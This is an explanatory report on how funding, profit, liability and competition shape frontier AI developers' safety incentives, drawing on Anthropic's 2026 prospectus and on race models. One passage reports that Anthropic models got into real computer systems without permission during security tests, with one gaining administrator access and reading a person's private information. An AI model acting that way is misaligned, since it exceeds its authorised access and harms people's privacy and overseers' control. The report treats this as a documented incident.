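# Economic levers on frontier AI: funding, profit and competition

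## How frontier AI is paid for, and what an economic lever does

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Training and running these models takes a great deal of compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. A developer without another large business to fund it needs outside money to buy that much compute.

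An economic lever is a measure that changes a developer's decision by changing how much money the developer would earn, pay, raise or lose as a result. Examples would be a tax on chips, a law that made developers pay for accidents, or a bank loan granted only on condition of safety tests. Such measures attract interest because a developer that moves fast keeps much of the reward, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

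### Who supplies what, and what they want

Developers sell access to their models, and they need those models to be among the best. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told prospective shareholders that its success depends in large part on continuing to build the most advanced models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Part of the reason is that competitors catch up quickly. Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observe in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) that a leading model usually has only a few months before a rival releases a better one and someone else gives away a comparable one for free. Google and Meta can pay for new models out of their other businesses, so a lever that cuts off outside funding has little effect on them.

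Chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD want demand for processors to keep growing. A few American cloud companies buy most of the advanced chips, install them in data centres and rent some of that capacity to developers. These companies want long commitments from developers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic has promised Amazon, Google and Microsoft minimum payments, which it owes even if it doesn't use the capacity. The same three companies resell Claude to their own customers and keep a fee.

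Investors put in cash and want their stake to gain value. For years, they were venture capital firms, private equity firms and sovereign wealth funds. The general public joined them in November 2026, when Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public), according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Lenders want interest and repayment, and have less to gain than shareholders from very fast growth. Some don't lend to the developer directly. In one arrangement that Hindustan Times describes, a company set up for the purpose borrows money to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic, and the chip maker Broadcom backs the debt.

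Customers differ in how much safety they ask for. CNAS expects businesses and governments to be more cautious buyers, and consumers to know less about what they are buying. A developer can also keep a model for its own use, for instance to build the next one, in which case no outside buyer can ask for safety. Even cautious buyers mostly ask for protection of their own interests. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its clients' data, but it has no special reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to help a stranger make a pathogen.

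Governments buy AI, approve data centres, control chip exports and regulate the industry. They want security but also want to stay ahead of other countries, so they do not always push developers towards caution. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. Anthropic sued, two judges ruled for different sides in separate cases, and appeals are under way. The government was putting economic pressure on a developer for being too restrictive, whereas most advocates of economic levers want to pressure developers to be more restrictive.

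### Investors who are also suppliers and rivals

These roles overlap a good deal. Anthropic describes the cloud companies in its share prospectus as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Google holds a stake in Anthropic, rents it chips, resells Claude and builds the competing Gemini models. Shortly before the listing, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic shares, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic's anchor investors?*. Several of the seven sell chips or computing power to Anthropic.

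OpenAI's position is similar. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculate that close to half of its 2025 costs went to Microsoft, which is also one of its investors. OpenAI's accounts became public through the press, and it has not filed them with a regulator. In July 2026 Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data centre project, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). An AI company can also own part of a supplier. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI agreed to become one of AMD's biggest shareholders. Critics call these deals circular, because money that a supplier invests comes back to it as payment for its goods.

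The overlap makes it hard to predict how an investor will use a lever. Suppose Google, as a shareholder, wants Anthropic to slow down for safety reasons. A slower Anthropic may rent fewer chips from Google and bring it smaller resale fees, but will also leave more of the market to Gemini. It is hard to tell from outside which of these effects matters most to Google. At least one contract term rewards growth. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, so their influence has to come through contracts.

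### Why safety can come up short

An externality is a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Factory smoke is the textbook case. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) gives the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent, where the victims bear costs that the company does not. The report adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

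Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. It is an unusual externality because the people who cause it may be among the victims. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build human-level AI, uses this feature to distinguish its model from the usual one, in which a third party bears all the harm. Sharing the danger gives a developer some reason to be careful, but not enough, because a company that weighs only its own losses ignores everyone else's.

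Some technical safety work is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. If one developer publishes a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its testers, every rival can adopt it and the public is safer whichever company does so, but the developer that did the research paid for all of it. Each company therefore has some reason to wait for another to go first.

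Safety effort is the staff, money, compute and time that a developer spends on lowering risk. A race is a kind of competition in which there is a reward for arriving before rivals, as when two laboratories seek the same patent. In a race, safety effort puts a developer at a disadvantage mainly by taking time. Bengio and colleagues note that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that prioritize speed.

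The theoretical case that developers spend too little on safety is stronger than the survey evidence cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal and economic study of compulsory insurance for AI. In that survey, 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority, or much more. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples of safety research included biased AI, and the study infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected ones. This is fairly weak evidence, because the survey measured researchers' views of priorities in their field rather than company budgets, and the inference about catastrophic risks rests on a shift between two wordings of a question.

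### From lever to risk

An economic lever changes a developer's payoff. This leads the developer to slow down or put more effort into safety, which lowers the risk. These effects multiply, so a lever that fails at any step has no effect on risk, and a step that has the opposite effect can increase it.

An economic measure may barely change a developer's payoff. The developer can pass a tax on to customers who have no alternative, or a supplier that wants the developer's business can absorb it. The targeted activity can also shift to a developer or country that the measure does not cover, which economists call leakage.

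Even when a lever changes a company's payoff, the people in charge may care about things other than profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Its founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to pace the training and release of the company's systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. If he keeps that promise when it is expensive, some levers are less necessary for Anthropic than its profits alone would suggest. But motives beyond profit can also weaken a lever, because a chief executive who believes the world is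 safer if his company stays ahead of a careless rival will pay a heavy fine to stay ahead.

Safety effort can fall in response to a measure that was supposed to raise it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical study of the companies that build models and the companies that adapt them, points to earlier work by Laufer and colleagues in which well-meant safety rules have this result. The two kinds of company have different incentives: if a rule obliges the adapter to make the product safe, the builder can leave the work to the adapter. (The study's own model covers ordinary accidents and leaves out catastrophic risk, so it can show that a lever may misfire but not how often one would in the case that matters most here.)

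Even if a lever changes a developer's behaviour, it may not reduce risk. A developer that holds back a finished model for three months but does nothing with the time only postpones the danger. Extra safety staff may work on preventing embarrassing answers, which customers notice, and neglect rarer and worse failures.

### Kinds of lever

It helps to sort levers by the thing they act on, because the weak step tends to differ from one kind to the next.

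| What the lever acts on | Examples | What changes for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Conditions on a loan; an investor's refusal to buy shares | How much it can raise, and on what terms |
| Profit | A tax on revenue; a government that buys only tested models | What a model earns once it is on sale |
| The cost of harm | Liability for damage; compulsory insurance | What it loses, or pays in advance, for harm to others |
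| The price of inputs | A tax on compute; a subsidy for safety research | What speed and safety effort cost |
| Competition itself | A rule that binds all competing developers; an agreement to go slower | What it loses to rivals by waiting |

Some measures belong in more than one row. Export controls on chips, for example, raise the price of an input for foreign developers and also change who is competing. Disclosure rules don't fit in any row, because publishing a test result costs a developer little by itself, but they give investors, customers and courts the information they need to use the other levers. CNAS urges policymakers to make developers more transparent so that investors and customers who want safety can influence them. Governments can also use these levers to encourage speed as easily as caution. In its first recommendation, on compute, CNAS asks the government to keep helping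 companies build data centres in the United States.

### An invented example: releasing three months early

In an example with made-up numbers, a developer with a new model nearly ready would earn $10 billion more by releasing it three months early than by waiting. Early release would also add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion (a million deaths, if each counts for $10 million). Multiplying the added chance by the cost gives an expected harm of $20 billion (0.002 × $10 trillion), none of which the developer pays.

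The developer therefore releases. A developer that cares only about money goes ahead whenever B > p × L, where B is its gain from early release, p is the added chance of catastrophe and L is what the developer itself would lose in one. If L is zero, any gain is enough. For society as a whole, the release is a loss of roughly $10 billion. The figure is rough because the developer's earnings are a poor measure of the benefit to society. Customers may gain more than they pay, and some of the earnings may be money a rival would otherwise have made.

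Making the developer pay for the harm would raise L, but only up to what the developer can lose. A developer that had to pay the full $10 trillion would face an expected bill of $20 billion against a gain of $10 billion, so it would wait. But no developer has $10 trillion. Suppose the catastrophe wiped out a company worth $2 trillion, about the value of Anthropic after its first day of trading. Its owners' expected loss is then 0.002 × $2 trillion, or $4 billion, so early release is still profitable. Waiting becomes the better choice only if the company has more than $5 trillion to lose. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it causes and the unpayable part does not deter it. Insurance could in principle cover that part, but IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* reports that Anthropic itself says no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could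 cover a catastrophic incident.

A charge due at release avoids this problem because it can be collected without waiting for a catastrophe. A charge above $10 billion makes the developer delay the release. Lenders would have to apply very heavy pressure to match that, since an extra percentage point of interest on $100 billion of debt costs $1 billion a year.

Competition also affects how much a developer gives up by waiting. Suppose $8 billion of the $10 billion is business the developer would take from a rival, and the other $2 billion comes from serving customers sooner. A rule that makes both companies wait costs each of them $2 billion, which is much easier to accept than giving up $10 billion alone. But a developer that breaks the rule while its rival obeys still collects the full $10 billion, so the penalty has to exceed that amount to deter cheating.

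Another option is to reduce the risk itself. If $3 billion of extra testing and repair could cut the added chance from 0.2 to 0.05 percentage points without delaying the release, expected harm would fall from $20 billion to $5 billion. The early release would then be worth having, even after paying for the testing ($10 billion − $5 billion − $3 billion = $2 billion). But the developer has no financial reason to do the testing, because it pays for the testing and not for the harm. A subsidy of $3 billion would remove that cost. A rule requiring the testing before release would also work, since the developer would still come out $7 billion ahead.

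All of this depends on the 0.2 figure, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure it. The break-even point is 0.1 percentage points, and a legislator setting the charge would probably hear estimates on both sides of it, with the lower ones coming from the company that wants to release. If the true figure is 0.05 without any extra testing, early release is good for society, and a charge of more than $10 billion would block it. Multiplying the probability of a loss by its size may also not be cautious enough when the losses are this large. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites work by Weitzman, and by Gollier, Jullien and Treich, that supports aggressive precaution when catastrophic outcomes are deeply uncertain.

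## How to identify what rewards speed

Outsiders can often estimate what a developer gains by moving fast, although nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe well. The best material so far comes from Anthropic, which filed a Form S-1 on October 26, 2026. This is the prospectus that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. On November 2 Anthropic filed an amended version with third-quarter results.

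A prospectus mixes evidence of different quality. Investors can sue a company over false figures, so the accounts deserve a good deal of trust. They can also sue over a danger the company failed to mention, so lawyers list every danger they can think of. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that 94 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus deal with risks. A warning there is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks the danger is. Passages on strategy are partly a pitch to investors. A signed contract to spend money is usually better evidence of what a company expects than its description of its mission.

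### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 alone was slightly higher. The second- and third-quarter figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and the first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

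| 2026, in billions of dollars | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Growth on the quarter before | | about 145% | 47% |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +0.97 | −0.57 |
| Net loss | 14.4 | 66.3 | 23.3 |

Quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, so growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentages. The operating result, which is the profit or loss from the ordinary running of the business, stayed fairly close to zero.

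The net loss is far larger, at $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but most of it was not money spent. About $72.4 billion came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can turn into shares. Suppose a lender puts in $1 billion for a note that converts into 1% of a company worth $100 billion. If the company's value triples, the lender's claim is now worth $3 billion. Accounting rules treat the claim as a debt, so the company has to record the extra $2 billion as a loss, although it has paid out no cash. Other shareholders do lose out, because they will own a smaller part of the company, but the recorded loss arises only because the company has become more valuable.

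Anthropic borrowed in this way from Amazon and Google, among others, and then its valuation rose sharply. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by a blogger who covers AI, puts the company's cash flow for the first half at plus $3.9 billion. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable, but "roughly breaking even" seems fairer given an operating loss of $1.3 billion over nine months. Cash flow matters for choosing a lever because lenders could dictate terms to a company that had really burned $80 billion in six months, but not to Anthropic.

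### Sales from the newest model

An analyst can find out whether a developer depends on its newest model by looking at sales by model age, changes in sales after a release, and what happens when a rival pulls ahead. Anthropic's sales figures fit its statement that it depends on building the most advanced models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of "last quarter's" revenue, but doesn't specify the quarter.

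That share exaggerates the reward, because many customers of a new Claude model switch to it from the old one, and most of them would have kept paying for the old one for a while. Falling prices are better evidence, because they mean that a developer that stops improving has to keep charging less for the same product. Yeni Şafak cites data from the research firm Morningstar in which the price of processing text with AI fell by 97% from the end of 2024. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September 2026, after OpenAI had cut its prices fivefold in July.

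Customers pay extra for the best models. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, free "open" models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

The third quarter offers a rough test of what happens when a developer falls behind. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. Customers disliked several versions of Opus, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed people. But he also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in those months. Anthropic also had too little compute to serve everyone who wanted to buy, which would slow sales however good the models were. Data from a single quarter isn't enough to separate these explanations.

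### What a six-week delay would cost

The accounts allow a rough estimate of how much revenue a delay would cost. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, the $16.96 billion of the third quarter would become $24.9 billion in the next (16.96 × 1.47). Suppose a delay sets the whole growth path back by six weeks, so that Anthropic earns the same amount in the first six weeks of the new quarter as it did in the last six weeks of the old one. Only seven of the quarter's 13 weeks of growth would then separate the two quarters, and revenue would be $20.9 billion (16.96 × 1.47^(7/13)), about $4 billion less than without the delay.

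This is an upper limit on the lost growth because it assumes that all growth comes from new models. Some growth comes from customers who find more uses for a model they already have, and some from new data centres that let Anthropic serve people it previously turned away. The cost falls to about $2 billion if new models account for only half of the growth, or if revenue grows by 25% a quarter instead of 47%. Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline. The estimate leaves out existing customers who move to a rival during the delay and never return. It also covers only one quarter, and a lasting lag would cost more in later quarters for as long as revenue kept growing.

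Four billion dollars is only about 3% of Anthropic's cash, but it is more than the company's adjusted operating profit for the third quarter, which The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) gives as $2.5 billion. Anthropic could afford to wait six weeks, but if it cared only about sales, a fine or charge of a few hundred million dollars probably wouldn't persuade it to wait. A three-month delay would cost about $8 billion on the same assumptions.

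### The next funding round

Investors pay for expected growth, so a delay can cost a developer much more in valuation than in sales. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. It announced at the same time that its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

In October Anthropic shared some financial details at an investor event. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang, 2026) reports that within about a week, some current and prospective investors lowered their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. The article does not name those investors. Stock markets around the world were falling at the time, so slower growth explains only part of the drop. But if it accounted for even a tenth, that would be $50 billion, more than the $4 billion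 of sales.

A lower valuation makes money more expensive to raise. A company worth $2 trillion gives up 4% of itself to raise $80 billion, while one worth $1.5 trillion gives up 5.3%. A lower valuation also affects employees who hold stock options. Anthropic has 1.77 billion options outstanding, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

Signs that this reward is driving decisions would include a low cash balance, releases timed just before a fundraising, and contracts that pay out only when revenue reaches a target, such as the $30 billion of Google funding. Anthropic's cash balance is currently high relative to its near-term commitments. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company held $131.8 billion at the end of September, before the share sale brought in more, and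 that $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due within 12 months. A company that roughly breaks even could cover those commitments without raising more money. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that a stronger financial position strengthened the company's resolve "to do the right thing", Hindustan Times reports.

A developer should feel the most pressure from its need for funding in the months before it raises money, and much less just afterwards. For Anthropic the pressure is likely to return, because the company has promised to spend $447.5 billion before December 2030, according to The Tribune.

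### Compute bills that do not shrink

Anthropic has promised to pay about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute. Muppidi and Hirsch cite a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion from the October filing. The largest amounts in the November version are about $161 billion for equipment leases linked to Broadcom, $121 billion for Google, up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI (the AI arm of SpaceX) and $110 billion for Amazon, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic plans to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips, but leaves this out of the total because the deal has no fixed dollar amount.

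A reader needs to check how much of such a total is firm. The SpaceXAI deal will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). But either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice after an initial period that ends in early 2027. Yeni Şafak, using the October filing, puts the commitments at $417 billion, excluding contracts that can be cancelled or are still being planned.

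Anthropic's income is much less certain than its bills. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in June customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future business. That is less than a sixth of what Anthropic owes over the next 12 months. Anthropic concludes in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

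Fixed bills reward speed because an idle server costs Anthropic as much as a busy one. When a new model brings in customers to fill capacity that Anthropic has already paid for, most of the extra revenue is profit, while delaying the model saves almost nothing. Because Anthropic books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, today's bills reflect how fast it expected to grow more than a year ago. If a lever is applied after a company has signed such contracts, the company may no longer be able to afford to slow down much.

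Reliance on a few large customers adds to the uncertainty. In 2025 two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Anthropic has since become less dependent on its largest customers. Customers outside the top five supplied 79% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 64% in the first.

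This reward is mostly latent at present because Anthropic has more demand than it can serve. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute to keep up, which was the main reason for its operating loss. The fixed bills would start to put pressure on the company if demand weakened. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. An early investor in Anthropic, unnamed by Axios, said that companies were starting to notice how much they spend on Claude. The evidence to watch is the share of capacity that is idle and the share of revenue under long contracts. Anthropic is trying to raise the second by offering discounts to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years.

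### The prize for leading

Some of the reward for speed lies in expected future profits. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Much of that price is a bet on the future, and informed people disagree about how good a bet it is. The Tech Portal reports that Morningstar puts fair value at $92 a share, while Melius Research has a two-year target of $155. Anthropic encourages high expectations by predicting in its prospectus that AI will change the economy more than industrialization or electricity did.

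How a developer divides scarce compute is stronger evidence than a prediction. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, and compute and infrastructure for research and future models at $9.7 billion. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives only $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure of every kind. The smaller figure fits the nine-month totals in the amended filing, so Kahn's $9.7 billion may include other research costs. On either count, Anthropic spent much more on building future models than on serving paying customers. It couldn't meet demand at the time, so it was giving up immediate sales for the sake of better models later.

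But that choice would also make sense for a company that cared only about next year's sales, since those depend on next year's model. Evidence of a prize separate from sales would be heavy spending on a lead that brings in no customers for years, or a share price that changes with a developer's rank even when its sales stay the same. It also matters whether the prize goes to the leader or to everyone near the front. Leads have been short so far, and Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Judging by sales so far, a developer needs to stay close to the front but not to be first.

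### Research sped up by the developer's own models

That could change if a lead in AI helped a developer extend its lead. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which then do the same. A developer that finishes a strong model early can immediately use it to help build the next one, and a tax on sales would not reduce this reward.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making this the core of the business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. The wording is his, not Anthropic's, but other statements partly support his reading. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to Financial Express. *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* (UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch report) adds that Anthropic expects it may soon reach its own threshold for sharply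 accelerated AI-driven progress. Anthropic warns that models could then improve faster than it can develop and test safety measures. It also admits that it has not always noticed such accelerations promptly.

The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures how much code Claude writes. The pace of research may still depend on how quickly people choose experiments and interpret results, or on how much compute is available to run them. Better evidence would be the time between model generations, the amount of compute a developer sets aside for its own AI researchers, and how long it uses a model internally before release. A controlled comparison of the same research project with and without the newest model would be better still. Anthropic has not found that any current model crosses its threshold, and it does not expect to be able to hand Claude the whole job of designing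 its successors safely. The reward for speed is still partly a forecast, but developers that believe the forecast already have a reason to hurry.

### OpenAI and the cloud companies

OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026. Until the prospectus becomes public, outsiders have only press figures and must infer OpenAI's incentives mostly from its actions. Its fivefold price cut in July could mean that it is willing to give up income to win customers, or just that its models had become cheaper to run.

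OpenAI's decision to delay going public is equally ambiguous, because a company worried about safety and one worried about its share price would both wait. Chief executive Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 and gave AI safety as the reason, Saini and Wang report. If so, OpenAI is putting caution ahead of money it could easily raise. Yeni Şafak reports instead that OpenAI wants to see how the market receives Anthropic first. Saini and Wang add that unsettled markets led other companies to postpone their listings that autumn.

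Better figures are available for the cloud companies, at least on their dealings with Anthropic. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and may add up to $15 billion, according to Hindustan Times. At the price of the share sale, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion. AllMind quotes Amazon's quarterly report, which records upward adjustments of about $50.5 billion for the second quarter of 2026. The rising valuation gave Anthropic its largest paper loss in the same quarter.

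Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also grown their business of reselling Claude. Customers who bought it through them supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, up from 11% in 2023. The fees Anthropic pays such partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier.

If Anthropic slowed down, Amazon and Google would lose more from the fall in value of their Anthropic shares than from lost resale fees. A 10% fall in Anthropic's value would cost each of them more than $10 billion on paper, over three times what Anthropic spent on sales, marketing and fees to all its partners in six months. Such investors therefore have a strong reason to want growth, apart from any wish to sell chips.

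Yeni Şafak reports that even Google and Meta are looking for outside funding to expand their data centres. It also describes a fear at the International Monetary Fund that disappointing AI profits would lower these linked companies' share prices, make their debts harder to repay and deprive them of promised revenue.

### Commercial reasons for care

Carelessness can also cost a developer money. Anthropic tells investors that catastrophic risks could bring lawsuits and damage its reputation. It has already had less serious incidents. Four of its models got into real computer systems without permission during security tests, which lasted about 10 to 34 hours and ran in an environment that another company had set up wrongly. One early model gained administrator access and read a person's private information. Anthropic suspended some tests and higher-risk training exercises afterwards. Separately,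 it delayed the start of training a new model by more than a month to protect its technology from theft. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, formally demanded information about the safety of Anthropic's products and other matters. Anthropic warns that this scrutiny could delay launches.

If customers punished such incidents, large customers would cut their spending or ask for independent tests before renewing a contract. There is little sign of spending cuts. Revenue from each of Anthropic's five largest customers reached a record in the third quarter.

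Enforcing its own rules costs Anthropic money as well. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its $33.24 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Anthropic keeps earning from these customers while it investigates them, so it earns less if it investigates faster. The company also concedes in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals without them.

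Business buyers want reliability, which rewards developers for testing carefully for ordinary faults but can also make them reluctant to withdraw a dangerous model. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic received an order to block foreign nationals from its top models. According to a technology executive quoted by ITPro, the company could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone, and customers who had not planned for this had to scramble. In a poll of 500 American executives by the software company Zapier, 47% said their business would stop working properly if its main AI supplier shut down tomorrow. The poll measures executives' fears, not what would happen, but a developer with such customers knows that an emergency shutdown could drive them to a competitor.

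## How to judge whether competition raises the risk

Companies in any market can lose customers to rivals, and fear of this usually makes them serve people better. Competition adds to catastrophic risk only if it leads developers to take fewer precautions, or to reach dangerous capabilities before anyone knows how to control them. No such catastrophe has happened yet, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models of the conditions that make competition dangerous. Checking whether those conditions hold requires facts about the companies.

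### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a model that several later ones build on. In the model, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

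A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability μ determines how much skipping precautions improves a team's chance of winning. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions can beat a fully careful team, no matter how skilled the careful team is. If μ is 5, skill usually decides the race.

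Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each team cuts its precautions until a better chance of winning no longer outweighs the added danger. With n teams, each settles at a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80% risk. More rivals make a team less careful because its carelessness only does harm if it wins, and it wins less often against more rivals.

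Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in most cases. Putting μ = 2 and e = 1 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When every team knows how capable all the teams are, the strongest always wins, but the size of its lead limits how much safety it can maintain. If the second team is close behind, the leader has to drop most of its precautions to stay ahead.

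Adding teams can reduce the danger, even in this model. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. So the number of competitors matters less when capability affects the outcome much more than recklessness does.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck to a version of the model with two competing states in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023). They call a race "decisive" if a small lead nearly guarantees victory, and measure decisiveness with a number m. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 in score gives a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%.

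Adding luck changes the result about information. When two rivals learn each other's capabilities, they relax if they are far apart and cut corners if they are close. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until m, which measures how decisive the race is, reaches 6, and more dangerous above that.

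Better information about a rival can slow a race or speed it up, and the Cold War offers examples of both. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had four. Better information would probably have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that the Soviet satellite program was further along than they had thought, and they sped up their own. These examples were picked to fit the theory, so they don't test it.

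### Racing for a prize that nobody wants anyone to win

Companies can also race to build a technology when each would prefer that nobody built it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that try to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms increases the share devoted to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

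The three also find a critical number of firms, below which a firm that builds AGI can expect to gain. When there are more firms than that, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

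Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, and an 80% chance of working, in which case the winner gains 10. The winner can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and every other firm can expect −20. All of them would be better off with no AGI, when each would get zero. But if a firm is sure that someone will build it, winning leaves that firm 8 better off than losing.

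If the loss from the catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 100, the winner can expect −192 and the others −200, so the difference is still 8. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the same result in its own model. The catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out of the decision about when to act. Making it larger therefore doesn't slow anyone down. If this is right, persuading developers that the danger is greater than they think would achieve little by itself. A developer that believed its own AI would be safer than its rival's would have even more reason to hurry.

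The result depends on assuming that a developer cannot make the outcome safer by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh drop that assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a full stop to a top speed of 1, and each sees what the other does. Safety, which could be the state of research on controlling AI, improves at a steady rate g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays at or below the safety level. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the chance usually grows with the gap between capability and safety.

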